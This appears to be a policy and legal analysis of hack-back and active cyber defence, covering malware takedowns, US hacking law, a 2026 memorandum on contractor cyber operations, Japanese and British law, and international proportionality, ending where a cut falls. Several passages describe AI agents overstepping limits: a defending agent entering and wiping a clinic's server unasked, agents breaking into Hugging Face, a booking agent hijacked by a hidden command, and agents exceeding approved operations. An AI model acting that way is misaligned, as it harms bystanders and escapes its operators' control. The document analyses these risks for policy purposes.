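Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, was built to damage centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Its destructive part activated only when it found particular Siemens industrial controllers connected to particular kinds of motor drive running at particular speeds. Stuxnet probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. It also infected about 100,000 computers, many of them outside Iran, whose owners had to find and remove it. Its developers had programmed it to stop spreading in June 2012.

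In June 2017 Russian military intelligence hid the NotPetya malware in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. This crudely targeted Ukraine, since the program's users were mostly companies that did business there. But many of those companies had networks that extended abroad, and NotPetya spread through them automatically, encrypting each computer's data with no practical way to recover it. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The White House put the total damage at about $10 billion.

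Stuxnet and Welchia differed mostly in their payloads, the part of a program that does the damage. Stuxnet's payload was highly discriminating and Welchia's was meant to help, but both programs spread indiscriminately. Anyone assessing a response therefore has to examine how it reaches its target as well as what it does there, because a check at the target cannot undo harm caused along the way.

A worm is also hard to stop once it has been released. In 2017 a security researcher activated a kill switch in WannaCry, a worm that encrypted people's files for ransom. The researcher writes in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* that the switch stopped the encryption but not the spreading, and that anyone who puts a bare server on the internet is still likely to see WannaCry infection attempts.

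### Comparing the cases

| Case | Court order | Spread by itself | Effect on other people's systems | Known harm to bystanders | Could it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welchia, 2003 | No | Yes | Deleted a worm and installed a patch | Clogged networks, halted visa checks | The infection, but not the disruption |
| Blue Security, 2006 | No | No | Sent mass requests to spammers' websites | Retaliation cut off blogs for hours | Service returned |
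| Stuxnet, found 2010 | No | Yes | Infected widely, damaged only matching equipment | Cleaning about 100,000 computers | The infection, but not the centrifuges |
| Coreflood, 2011 | Yes | No | Paused malware; deleted it with consent | None reported | The pause, easily |
| No-IP, 2014 | Yes | No | Redirected 23 domains | 1.8 million customers cut off | Yes, after up to two days |
| BrickerBot, 2017 | No | No | Disabled insecure devices | Owners lost devices and service | Often not |
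| NotPetya, 2017 | No | Yes | Encrypted whole computers | About $10 billion | Only from backups |
| Exchange, 2021 | Yes | No | Deleted hundreds of web shells | None reported | The FBI kept copies |
| PlugX, 2024–25 | Yes | No | Made malware delete itself | None reported | Only by reinstalling malware |
| Routers, April 2026 | Yes | No | Restored settings, blocked intruders | None reported | Yes, by the owner |

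All three self-spreading programs reached far more computers than their purpose required and harmed bystanders, because a worm's author gives up control over where it goes.

Harm was also more common without a court order, but this is harder to interpret. All five cases without an order harmed bystanders, while No-IP was the only one of the five with an order that had reported harm. As in No-IP, the judges in the other four cases usually heard only one side. The narrow scope of what they approved probably protected bystanders. If the FBI had made an error in its list of web shells, the command would most likely have found no file to delete. Microsoft's error in handling No-IP's traffic harmed everyone who depended on 23 shared domains. Applying for a warrant does give officials a reason to write down their targets, tests and limits in advance, and a judge can refuse a vague application. But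 a judge can't test a server, and needs to hear from somebody who knows what else depends on it.

Every operation recorded as having removed only known code and tested the command first did little harm. Microsoft's plan for No-IP would also have looked narrow, since Microsoft intended to block only listed hostnames. A realistic test at the expected query volume might have exposed the problem. Testing has to cover the whole operation, including the parts meant to spare bystanders.

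Notice couldn't have prevented damage in the Exchange and PlugX cases, because it came after the operations. Officials delayed it because they feared that publicity would let the hackers change their malware. Notice was useful for the repairs that followed. An FBI agent told the court that the decline of Coreflood was probably due in large part to the notification of victims. Being able to reverse a response limits how long harm lasts, but it doesn't make the response harmless, as the effect on No-IP's customers shows.

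These comparisons can't show how much each feature contributes, because the features occur together. The careful government operations had a court order, known code, tests and some form of notice, while BrickerBot had none of these. There are also only ten cases, chosen because they are well known, and spectacular failures become better known than quiet ones.

The word "none" in the table is weaker evidence of safety than it appears. For most of the court-supervised operations, the evidence that nothing went wrong comes from the agency that carried them out. Many owners didn't know they had PlugX or a web shell, so if a server failed on the night of the operation, they might have blamed an ordinary fault. Coreflood's 24 consenting victims are better evidence because the FBI was in contact with them. But even with no complaints from those 24, the rule of thumb for trials without a failure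 implies that as many as one victim in eight could have trouble. The 19,000 computers don't count as 19,000 separate trials, since computers in one organisation tend to have the same software.

The cases also don't show what would have happened without a response. A few broken servers would have been minor harm compared with somebody using the remaining web shells to encrypt hundreds of companies' email. But if the hackers had abandoned the shells, the FBI entered hundreds of private computers with little benefit.

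### Applying the lessons to agents that adapt

Of the rules these cases suggest, the one against self-spreading responses applies most directly to AI agents. It may matter more for a defending agent that can choose its own route, because its author would know even less about where it might end up. Welchia's author was also trying to help, so proposals to release self-spreading programs against rogue AI need to address the damage that worm caused.

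Removing only known code will be harder against AI agents. The FBI could list web shells by their exact locations because they stayed in place for weeks. An AI agent can rewrite its tools, rename its files or move to another account while officials are still preparing the list, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from short-lived sandboxes. A defender would have to identify its target by something more lasting, such as a stolen login, an account with a model provider or a rented server. These are more likely than a malicious file to have a legitimate user, so acting against them may put more bystanders at risk.

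Defenders may also be unable to use the attacker's own commands against an AI agent. PlugX could delete itself because its makers had written a command for that, and every copy ran it in the same way. An AI agent's operator may be able to shut it down just as cleanly, but an outsider can't count on finding such a command, and planted instructions have become a poor substitute.

Tests would also be less informative for AI agents than for PlugX. A successful test on one copy of PlugX is good evidence about the other copies, but an AI agent that loses access to a server might give up in one trial and break in somewhere else in the next. Defenders would need to run many trials and watch what the agent does afterwards, including to systems they don't own. The same problem arises if the defender's own agent composes commands during an attack, because nobody has tested those commands. The defender's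 agent could instead choose from a short list of commands that people have tested on the same software.

Notifying a victim can alert an attacker who is able to read the victim's messages. The FBI planned to email the owners of hacked email servers, which was reasonable once it had removed the web shells but would have been risky before. An AI agent still in the server could read the warning within seconds and change its methods before the owner opened it. It would be safer to telephone the owner, or to tell the hosting company through an account the intruder can't reach.

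Adaptation also makes it less effective to remove an intruder without closing the way in. In 2021, owners could still hope to install the patch before anyone returned. If an agent tries the same flaw again a minute later, deleting its files might achieve almost nothing, and even slight harm to the owner would be hard to justify. The router operation suggests a compromise in which the defender closes the way in with a change the owner can reverse.

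Temporary measures like the stop command used against Coreflood are also promising, because a mistaken one ends by itself unless someone renews it. But renewing them takes work. The FBI told the court in June 2011 that its substitute server used considerable resources because people had to watch it closely, and that Coreflood would start running again on the remaining infected computers once the server was switched off.

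## National laws on acting outside one's own network

Under hacking laws, whether an act is legal depends first on who is acting and with whose permission. The amount of harm usually matters later, in setting the sentence or the damages. In 2021, for example, a judge let the FBI delete web shells from other people's servers. In most countries, a private company that deleted the same files without permission would have committed a crime, however carefully it worked.

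### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. It also forbids intentionally causing damage without authorisation by knowingly sending a program, code or command. The damage offence can carry up to ten years in prison for a first offence. *Trump Admin Cyber Strategy Centers Private Sector in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Cooper, Chertoff and Pillay, 2026) notes that the Act covers essentially any device connected to the internet.

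The password that the pharmacy's intruder left in a script therefore doesn't authorise the pharmacy to enter the clinic's server, because a thief can't give that permission. The clinic can give it, and perhaps the cloud company can too under its contract. Owning the stolen records doesn't give the pharmacy a right to enter the computer that holds them either. The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in 2021, ruling that someone who uses a valid account for an improper purpose does not break the law merely by doing so. Raghavan, Engelking and Tang (2026), in *Cyber Offense*, think this ruling is unlikely to help a defender who has no permission to use the other system at all.

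The CFAA has no exception for victims who counterattack. In a 2012 debate, Eugene Volokh suggested that the traditional right to defend property might excuse some counterattacks, and Orin Kerr argued that it did not carry over to this statute. No federal court appears to have accepted the defence, so a company relying on it would put its employees at risk of prison. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 similarly let companies monitor and defend their own systems but excluded operations against an attacker's.

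An exemption covers the "lawfully authorized investigative, protective, or intelligence activity" of government agencies. Cooper and colleagues point out that no court has decided whether it protects a company working for an agency, and they think it is very unlikely to protect a company acting independently.

The practical rule, according to Raghavan and colleagues, is that actions inside an organisation's own network are generally permissible and actions beyond it carry legal risk. Honeypots and false records are fine. A beacon becomes legally doubtful once someone has taken the file that contains it, because it then runs on another person's computer. Cooper and colleagues mention the possible argument that a thief consents to the beacon by taking the file, but this fails when the file ends up on the clinic's server, since the clinic took nothing.

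The decoy system Mantis has one defense that seems to violate laws against unauthorized access and one that seems to comply with them. A defender who uses its counterstrike to enter an attacker's host does so without the owner's permission, and Raghavan and colleagues warn that permission obtained by deception may not count either. Its tarpit seems much safer legally because it only responds to an agent that keeps sending requests, though it deliberately wastes someone's computing time. No court appears to have ruled on either defense.

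People who suffer damage or loss from a violation can also sue under the same Act, usually if they have lost at least $5,000 within a year. The clinic could therefore sue the pharmacy for wiping its appointment book, even if prosecutors sympathised with the pharmacy. Most US states also have their own hacking laws.

A company that wants to act against an attacker's infrastructure can instead ask a court for an order. Microsoft has done this since 2013, and in 2020 it obtained an emergency order to disable the control servers of Trickbot, a criminal botnet. Google has since used court orders to take dozens of domains from IPIDEA, a large network that routed traffic through people's home connections. Raghavan and colleagues recommend this approach for its transparency and due process. Court review does not guarantee that bystanders are safe, as the harm to No-IP's customers showed, but it allows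 someone other than the victim to refuse the action.

### The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills

Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, tried to give victims limited rights through the Active Cyber Defense Certainty bills of 2017 and 2019. The bills would have allowed beacons that help to identify an attacker. They would also have given victims of persistent intrusions a defence to federal hacking charges if they entered the attacker's computer to gather evidence of who was responsible, disrupt the continuing attack or study the attacker's methods.

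A defender had to notify the FBI and wait for it to acknowledge the notice before acting. The defence did not cover destroying other people's data, recklessly causing injury or financial loss, or endangering public health or safety. It also excluded intentionally breaking into an "intermediary" computer, meaning one that an attacker had used but did not own or mainly control. Victims of a mistake could still sue, and the defence would have expired after two years.

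The clinic's server is an intermediary computer, so neither bill would have allowed the pharmacy to enter it. Protecting intermediaries was sensible, but it made the bills much less useful because most attacks come through such machines. The bills would have punished only intentional intrusion into an intermediary, so a mistaken intrusion might have gone unpunished, and the owner would have had to sue.

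Neither bill got out of committee. Cooper and colleagues report that officials at the Justice Department and the National Security Agency were sceptical about involving private companies. The bills offered a defence to federal charges, but companies would still have faced state laws, foreign laws and civil suits. In 2025, Representative David Schweikert introduced a bill that would let the president commission private parties to seize cybercriminals and their property abroad, as governments once commissioned privateers. It went to the House Foreign Affairs Committee.

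### The dispute over private hack-back

Supporters of a larger private role first cite the size of the problem. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* puts the losses that American consumers reported in 2025 at more than $20.8 billion. CSIS's *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* adds that some large companies effectively have the intelligence capabilities of a state and are eager to use them. The losses are a good reason to want more action, but they don't show that hacking back would reduce them. Criminal groups have often recovered from coordinated police takedowns. Companies can also share what they know without breaking into networks themselves.

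Speed is a better argument for letting a victim act outside its own network, because the victim sees the attack first and may have only minutes before the attacker moves. But the victim can already close its own connections in that time, so the argument holds only if it also needs to act elsewhere that quickly. It would also know least about the machine at the other end at that point.

Supporters also hope to deter attackers by inflicting losses on them. This might work against a ransomware gang that has invested years in its servers and reputation. It is less promising against someone who runs agents from stolen accounts, since the account holders suffer most of the losses.

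Critics worry most about innocent owners and about retaliation. When the FBI disrupted Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking operation, the hackers flooded the FBI and its partners with traffic and stopped once they realised whom they were attacking. Raghavan and colleagues observe that a private company would not have that protection. One reply is to begin with safer targets. DeSombre Bernsen and Bratus, in *From Chaos to Capability*, argue for a pilot against low-risk actors such as cryptocurrency scammers, and CSIS suggests seizing criminals' cryptocurrency wallets. This would reduce the danger considerably, but seizing a wallet would provide little evidence of whether a company could safely enter a rented server.

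Citizen Lab's *The Perils of Privatized Cyberwarfare* (2026) summarises Ron Deibert's argument that private offensive operations complicate oversight, create counterintelligence risks and strengthen a corrupt industry. Government direction is the obvious answer to the oversight problem. It does less to keep the industry from growing stronger, since a company that makes its money from operations has a reason to propose more of them.

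Taken together, the arguments in favour support giving the government more capacity, including hired capacity, much more strongly than they support letting each victim decide for itself. The US government chose the first approach in August 2026.

### The memorandum of 12 August 2026

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) orders the creation of a programme in which companies carry out cyber operations for the federal government. These include surveillance operations, which secretly enter a system to collect information, and effects operations, which manipulate, disrupt or destroy systems or data. One official from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security co-direct the programme.

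Companies must pass vetting and sign a contract with one of the two departments. The vetting covers technical skill, past performance, security and personnel. The directors must review each company at least once a year. The pharmacy would not qualify, but it could pass information about the attack to a qualified company, which could then propose an operation.

The targets are foreign groups that commit cybercrime against the United States, its people or its interests. The text excludes a group only if it is an institutional part of a foreign government or "wholly operated" under one's direction, a narrower exclusion than CSIS suggests when it describes state-associated groups as off limits. Officials are to assume that a group is neither unless clear intelligence shows otherwise, so a gang that works partly for Russian intelligence could be a target. *The Russian hurdle in Trump's new offensive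 cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) points out how hard it is to separate criminals from the government in Russia. The presumption favours acting in doubtful cases, although a mistake could mean that an American contractor has attacked a foreign state.

The directors must review every operation and approve it in writing before the company acts. They cannot approve one that is likely to cause death or serious injury, or to amount to a use of force or an armed attack under international law. This limits the directors' delegated authority but doesn't clearly ban such operations, although the memorandum names no one else who could approve them. If shutting down a server had a one-in-ten chance of killing a hospital patient, death would arguably not count as "likely".

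Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to 'Hack Back'* (2026) describes a bond of at least $1 million as compulsory, but the memorandum only permits the departments to require one. A company forfeits the bond if it breaks its contract, and the memorandum does not direct the money to the people harmed. A $1 million bond split among the 1.8 million customers cut off in the No-IP case would give each about 56 cents.

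A company that discovers its operation has gone beyond the approved limits must stop, minimise the effects and notify the programme's coordination centre, which tells the Justice Department. The memorandum's examples are operations that unintentionally target an American, a computer in the United States or one that an American controls. Unintentionally entering a clinic's computers in Ohio would therefore trigger the duty, while entering a clinic's computers in Lyon would do so only if it went beyond what the directors had approved.

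The programme must comply with US and international law, but its public text sets no test of its own for harm to foreign bystanders short of death or serious injury. This is its largest gap on discrimination and proportionality. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy asks how officials will weigh lost data, disrupted services and effects on shared cloud systems, and how confident they must be about a target. The procedures or the memorandum's classified annex could cover these points.

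### What the government has done since August

The two directors had sixty days, until 11 October, to establish the operating procedures. On 15 October, *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not resolved payment and protections for companies. By early December, neither department appeared to have published any procedures. The memorandum doesn't require publication, so the procedures may exist in secret, but then the owner of a foreign clinic couldn't find out what protection the clinic has. The directors' first report to the White House is due in February 2027.

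Companies may not be eager to join. In *The Clear, the Muddy, and the Insoluble*, Bailey (2026), who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, expects executives of the companies big enough to matter to avoid such poorly defined risks. The legal risk abroad is especially hard to remove. Cooley notes that an American contract gives no immunity from another country's hacking laws, so an employee who entered a French server with full approval from Washington could still face charges in France.

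### AI agents as targets under the memorandum

An agent that no one controls doesn't fit the definition of a target well. "Group" ordinarily means people, and an agent running on abandoned computing time has no nationality and probably can't commit a crime. If a foreign gang released the agent and then lost control of it, officials could still treat the gang as the target and the agent as its tool. If nobody knows who released it, officials can't rely on the presumption about governments, which applies only once they have found a foreign group.

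The programme does not cover an American laboratory's agent, since the laboratory is neither foreign nor a criminal gang. But officials could easily have mistaken the July intruders for a foreign criminal group, since nobody knew during the attack that the agents were OpenAI's. A participating company sent after them might have entered the container at Modal, an American cloud company, and then had to stop and report itself. Any activity the government knowingly directs at Americans needs whatever further authorisation the law requires, such as a warrant.

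A hijacked agent is the most troubling case. If criminals in one country take over an AI booking agent that belongs to a travel agency in another, the agency is not a target. But the directors could approve an operation against the criminals that passes through the agency's computers, because the programme exists to enter systems without their owners' permission. The definition of a target doesn't limit whose property an operation may use or damage on the way to that target.

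Approving each operation separately is far too slow to stop an attack in progress. If the pharmacy's intruder copies 3,000 records a minute and the two departments take two hours to agree, which would be remarkably quick, it will have copied 360,000 by then. The sandboxes in the July case lasted only minutes. Nick Leiserson, a panellist quoted in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Inside the Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), sees a general conflict in which the time saved by giving companies more freedom is lost to checking that they don't disrupt another agency's investigation.

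The pharmacy can cancel the stolen login without asking anybody, which makes this less damaging than it sounds. Slow approval is tolerable for operations against long-lived targets, such as a gang's payment system or a server it has rented for a year, and it gives officials time to find out who else uses the server. Faster operations would need one written approval that covers a set of actions in advance, and the memorandum doesn't make clear whether a single approval can do that.

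The memorandum encourages officials to automate parts of the programme, subject to its other requirements. Software could draft a proposal or check a target against a list, but the directors would still have to approve the operation. The risk is greater if the company then uses an AI agent to carry out the operation. Crowell's *License to Hack?* (2026) warns that such an agent could exceed the approved limits at machine speed. The company's duty to stop begins when it discovers the problem, and by then the agent may have entered a dozen more machines.

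### Japan and the United Kingdom

Japan has also authorised its government to act outside its own networks, but private companies get no right to hack back. In May 2025 its parliament passed two linked laws, usually called the active cyber defence law, which take effect in stages through 2027. Specially designated police officers may enter a computer involved in an attack and neutralise the threat if there is an urgent need to prevent serious harm to life, health or property. They may also order the computer's administrator to deal with the threat. The prime minister can give the armed forces a similar task when a highly organised attack from abroad threatens important systems.

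An independent commission must normally approve these measures beforehand. If there is no time, officers may act first and notify the commission afterwards. Police must also consult the foreign minister before acting on a computer abroad.

The Japanese test is easier to apply to AI agents because it depends on what a computer is doing and how dangerous that is, so officers don't have to find a foreign group behind it. The law could therefore cover an agent that has no operator or has escaped from a laboratory. It could also cover the clinic's server, so innocent owners have to rely on the requirement of serious danger and on the commission for protection. The emergency exception may weaken the commission's role. Almost every attack by a fast agent leaves no time for approval, and if officers use the exception routinely, the commission will mostly review operations after they have happened.

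British law also denies victims a right to strike back. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes unauthorised access to a computer a crime, and unauthorised damage a more serious one. Police and intelligence agencies can get a warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to interfere with equipment in order to obtain information. A minister or senior police officer must consider the interference necessary and proportionate, including whether less intrusive means would do, and a judicial commissioner must then approve the decision. In urgent cases the commissioner reviews it afterwards, within three working days. Operations meant to disrupt a computer, especially abroad, rest on other statutes and don't all need a commissioner's approval.

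| | United States, August memorandum | Japan, 2025 law | United Kingdom, equipment warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Vetted companies working for the government | Police, or the armed forces in grave cases | Police and intelligence agencies |
| Main condition | A foreign group commits cybercrime against US interests | A computer involved in an attack poses an urgent, serious danger | Interference is necessary and proportionate for a purpose such as fighting serious crime |
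| Who approves | Two government officials | An independent commission | A minister or senior officer, then a judicial commissioner |
| When there is no time | No exception in the public text | Act, then notify the commission | Act, then submit to review within three working days |

Of the three, the British warrant comes closest to a direct test of necessity and proportionality, and the Japanese law deals best with an unknown operator. The American programme is the only one that hires companies to do the work, and its public rules say the least about bystanders. (US officials can still use ordinary warrants, as they did against the web shells.)

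### Who is liable when an agent breaks in

Suppose the pharmacy tells its defending agent to protect customers' records, and the agent finds the clinic's password, logs in and wipes the server without asking anyone. According to the headline of Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026), a federal appeals court's position is that an AI agent can't violate the hacking law, though the person using it might.

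Whether anyone at the pharmacy has committed a crime depends largely on intent. A manager who set the agent up to hack back is in much the same position as someone who typed the commands. If the agent had already broken into two other companies and the manager left it running, a prosecutor could argue that the manager knew what would happen. If the wiping was a complete surprise, the case against the manager is weak. As *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) explains, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in.

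*AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) says this also largely explains why nobody had charged OpenAI over the July intrusion by mid-October. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (ABC News, 2026) reports that FBI director Kash Patel told Congress the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. That policy would leave accidental intrusions almost entirely to civil courts and regulators.

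A company that hacks back deliberately, after careful checks, runs a greater risk of prosecution than one whose badly supervised agent does the same thing by accident. Criminal law often treats intended harm more severely, usually for good reason, but here the difference gives managers an incentive to issue vague instructions and not read the logs.

Mills reports that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Such a law could remove the incentive for operators to ignore what their agents do, but it would need to distinguish careless operators from victims. The travel agency whose agent read a hidden command is also an operator, and prosecuting it for being a victim would be harsh. A duty to take reasonable precautions and to stop an agent promptly after a warning would cover the careless manager but not most owners whose agents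 were hijacked.

Civil liability is broader, but the CFAA adds little to it in accidental cases because a claimant must still prove a violation, which requires intent. The clinic would do better to sue for negligence, arguing that a careful company would not have given an agent the means to enter other people's servers. But courts in many American states restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, so a clinic that lost a week's income but no property might recover little.

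Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the AI companies to a tiger's owner who left the cage unlocked. Under the traditional common-law rule, the owner pays for injuries the tiger causes even if the cage was securely locked. Weil (2026) argues in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* for changes that would make AI companies liable for what their systems do. Weil had argued in 2024 for strict liability, meaning liability without proof of fault, for the most dangerous AI development. Applied to defending agents, strict liability would give the pharmacy a strong reason to keep its agent inside its own network. The clinic would also not have to reconstruct what went wrong inside someone else's software.

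Raghavan and colleagues think liability could fall on the network's operator, the software's developer and the organisation that deployed the agent. The pharmacy is the natural first defendant because it decided what the agent was for and which tools it could use. The developer bears more responsibility if it advertised an agent that stays inside the customer's network and the agent left it. Contracts between the two companies can divide the damages, but they can't remove a claim by the clinic, which isn't a party to them.

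Working for the government reduces a company's legal risk but does not remove it. Crowell finds no protection from civil suits in the August memorandum. On the Institute for Security and Technology's panel, Bailey said that a company is protected only while it follows the government's directions and exercises no discretion of its own. This is a problem for a company that wants to use an AI agent, because agents are useful largely for deciding what to do next. If the agent chooses a route through the clinic's server that no official approved, the company may lose its protection.

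CSIS recommends that Congress give participating companies blanket legal protection for the first year and then reconsider. This would make companies more willing to join, but the clinic could lose its right to sue for damage done in the name of its own government or a foreign one. If Congress wants to protect the companies, it should compensate bystanders itself. *Partners or Provocateurs?* (Seymour and Wales, 2025) listed responsibility for harm to innocent third parties as an unresolved question a year before the memorandum, and the memorandum's public text still doesn't assign that responsibility to anyone.

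## Proportionality and distinction in international law

A contract or a warrant can make it legal under American law to disable a server in Lyon, but France may still complain that the United States has broken international law. International law has well-developed rules on proportionality, but lawyers use the word for three different tests, and a response that passes one can fail another.

### The Tallinn Manual and its successor

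No treaty deals specifically with cyber operations between states, so lawyers must work out how older rules apply. Their usual guide is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), in which nineteen experts set out 154 rules and recorded where they disagreed. NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia, the CCDCOE, organised the work. The CCDCOE states on its *Tallinn Manual* page that the book represents only its authors' views, not those of NATO or any government. The Congressional Research Service (2023) calls it academic and non-binding.

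Much of the Manual's peacetime law comes from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. Courts and governments mostly accept the Articles as a fair statement of customary law, even though they are not a treaty either. Customary law consists of practices that states follow because they consider them legally required.

A third edition of the Tallinn Manual is in preparation. CCDCOE invited experts to contribute in 2021, and Michael Schmitt, who directed the second edition, took charge of this one too. Just Security's profile of *Marko Milanovic*, another of its editors, still describes the project as ongoing. Governments' own statements carry more legal weight than any manual, but few exist. Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, counts 37 states that have published positions,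 fewer than a fifth of the UN's members. The African Union and the European Union also issued common positions in 2024.

### Three tests with the same name

In the Lieber Institute's *Parsing Proportionality*, Schmitt warns against applying a test from one area of law in another. Each of the three most relevant tests is, by coincidence, connected to an Article 51.

| | Countermeasures | Self-defence | Armed conflict |
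|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Another state has broken an obligation | A state has suffered an armed attack | A war is under way |
| Tallinn rule | 23 | 72 | 113 |
| Main source | Article 51 of the Articles on State Responsibility | Customary law, which limits the right in Article 51 of the UN Charter | Articles 51 and 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions |
| The test | The response must be commensurate with the injury | The response may use the force needed to end the attack | Expected civilian harm must not be excessive compared with the expected military advantage |

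A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop its own unlawful act or repair the damage. Proportionality here has roughly its everyday meaning, but the comparison also includes the importance of the rights on each side. In a 1978 case, France had stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by moving to suspend French flights to Los Angeles. The arbitrators considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and found that the American response was not clearly disproportionate.

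In self-defence, a state may lawfully use the force needed to stop an attack, even if this does more damage than the state has suffered. It may answer a cyberattack with a missile if nothing milder would work. If several options are feasible, it must choose the least harmful. Schmitt holds that, apart from this requirement, harm to civilians is a matter for the law of armed conflict and does not directly affect whether self-defence is proportionate. O'Meara (2025), in *Exploring the Necessity and Proportionality of Self-Defense in the Cyber Context*, disagrees, arguing that the defence as a whole must also avoid excessive effects on civilians and other states. The disagreement matters a great deal when the target is a server that thousands of other people use.

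The armed-conflict test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect before the attack, and it sets no fixed ratio of civilian to military losses. Killing the commander of a major unit might justify considerable civilian harm, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify none. Civilian deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects count as harm, but inconvenience does not.

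### One server under the three tests

Suppose a hostile agent is shutting down the laboratory and records systems of twelve hospitals in Country A. The agent runs on a rented server in Country B, and the same server handles ticket sales for B's island ferries. A's government has a defending agent that can pause the server for a day or erase it, and A's air force could bomb the data centre. Assume for now that B's government ordered the attack and that A has tried and failed to block it.

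| Response | As a countermeasure | In self-defence | In an armed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause the server for a day | Probably lawful | Lawful if nothing milder would end the attack | Lawful if the server is a military target |
| Erase the server | Doubtful, because the loss is permanent | Lawful only if a pause would not end the attack | Lawful if civilian harm is not excessive and no gentler method would do as well |
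| Bomb the data centre | Unlawful | Lawful only if no milder method would work | As for erasing, but with far more civilian harm to count |

If the attack has delayed treatment but not seriously hurt anyone, A will probably have to rely on countermeasures. One day without ferry tickets is a modest harm compared with the disruption of twelve hospitals. A could also target something else in B, such as a government website, because a countermeasure does not have to hit the body that committed the wrong. But the response must be proportionate to the injury. If the agent had only taken one hospital's website offline for an hour, A could not shut down the ticket system for a week, even if nothing less would persuade B to stop. Countermeasures may not use force or violate fundamental human rights, so A probably could not target a server that dispatched ambulances.

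Patients may also start to die. In June 2024, a cyberattack disrupted blood services at London hospitals, causing one death and 14 cases of moderate harm, according to the Lieber Institute's *The Internal Proportionality Assessment in Cyberspace* (2025), by Kolb and Germanier. If the harm in A is grave enough to make this an armed attack, A may use whatever force is needed to end it, which might be more or less than a countermeasure would allow. Erasing the server is unlawful if a one-day pause would end the attack, no matter how many patients have died, but it may become lawful if the hostile agent restarts after every pause.

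International law has no settled threshold for an armed attack. The International Court of Justice reserves the term for the "most grave" uses of force, whereas the United States applies it to any use of force. Arimatsu and Schmitt report in *The Plea of Necessity* (2021) that no state had yet relied on self-defence to justify a response to a cyber operation.

It is also unclear how early A may act. O'Meara distinguishes preparing for an attack, for instance by leaving a way back into a network, from being committed to one. Even states that accept self-defence against an imminent attack would normally require the attacker to be committed. An AI agent inside a hospital's network can go from exploring to destroying in seconds, so A may learn that the agent is committed too late to stop it. Treating every such intrusion as an imminent attack would solve this, but would also let states use force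 against much ordinary spying.

If A and B are already at war and B's army runs the agent, A may attack the server because it contributes to B's military operations. Delays to ferry passengers then don't count in the proportionality assessment, and A might be able to erase the server, which it probably couldn't do as a countermeasure. Deaths do count, so the assessment changes if the server dispatches ambulances and an outage would probably kill several people. The attack then looks excessive if the hostile agent could move elsewhere within an hour, since the military advantage is slight, but it might not be if erasing the server would save all twelve hospitals. In either case, A has to stop only the hostile agent and leave the rest of the server running if it can.

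### Whether a state is responsible for an agent

In the example, B's government ordered the attack. A countermeasure against B requires such an order or some other basis for holding B responsible. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, such as its army, and for that of private people mainly when it instructs, directs or controls them.

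*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) argues that the rule on state organs settles the case of an autonomous system fielded by a military cyber command. The state is responsible regardless of who or what carried out the act. This is convincing, since a state is responsible for a missile even if nobody was steering it. A state also answers for organs that exceed their instructions, so it would be strange if it did not answer for an AI agent that did the same.

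Other writers see a larger gap. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* describes an accountability vacuum, partly because the law of armed conflict assumes human operators. *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence* argues that attribution and sovereignty depend on identifiable human intent. That claim is too strong for states, because the general law of state responsibility doesn't require intent, although particular obligations may. It is more accurate for individuals. To convict a commander of a disproportionate attack, the International Criminal Court needs proof that the commander knew the civilian harm would be clearly excessive. A commander who honestly failed to foresee what an agent would do could be acquitted even if the state owed compensation.

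Agents that no state has deployed are harder to deal with. A criminal gang's agent does not become state B's agent just because it runs on a server in B, and neither does an agent that has escaped from a company's test. If an outsider hijacks an agent belonging to B's government and attacks with it, the attack is probably the outsider's act, although B may be at fault for letting it continue. O'Meara concludes that a state is not allowed to respond with force if it cannot identify the attacker. He notes that this is a problem for any automated defence that goes beyond passive measures such as firewalls and honeypots.

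A state that takes a countermeasure also bears the risk of being wrong. If A blames B by mistake, pausing the server was unlawful, and A owes full reparation. The ferry company would usually have to rely on B's government to claim that reparation.

States disagree about whether self-defence covers attacks with no state behind them. Most of the Tallinn experts thought that it could, and that a victim state may act on another state's territory if that state is unwilling or unable to stop the attackers. France rejects the "unwilling or unable" argument for cyber operations, and O'Meara finds too little state practice to call it established law. Its supporters mostly had terrorist groups in mind, so using it against an agent with no operator would stretch a doctrine that many states don't accept.

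### Notice, reversibility and who may act

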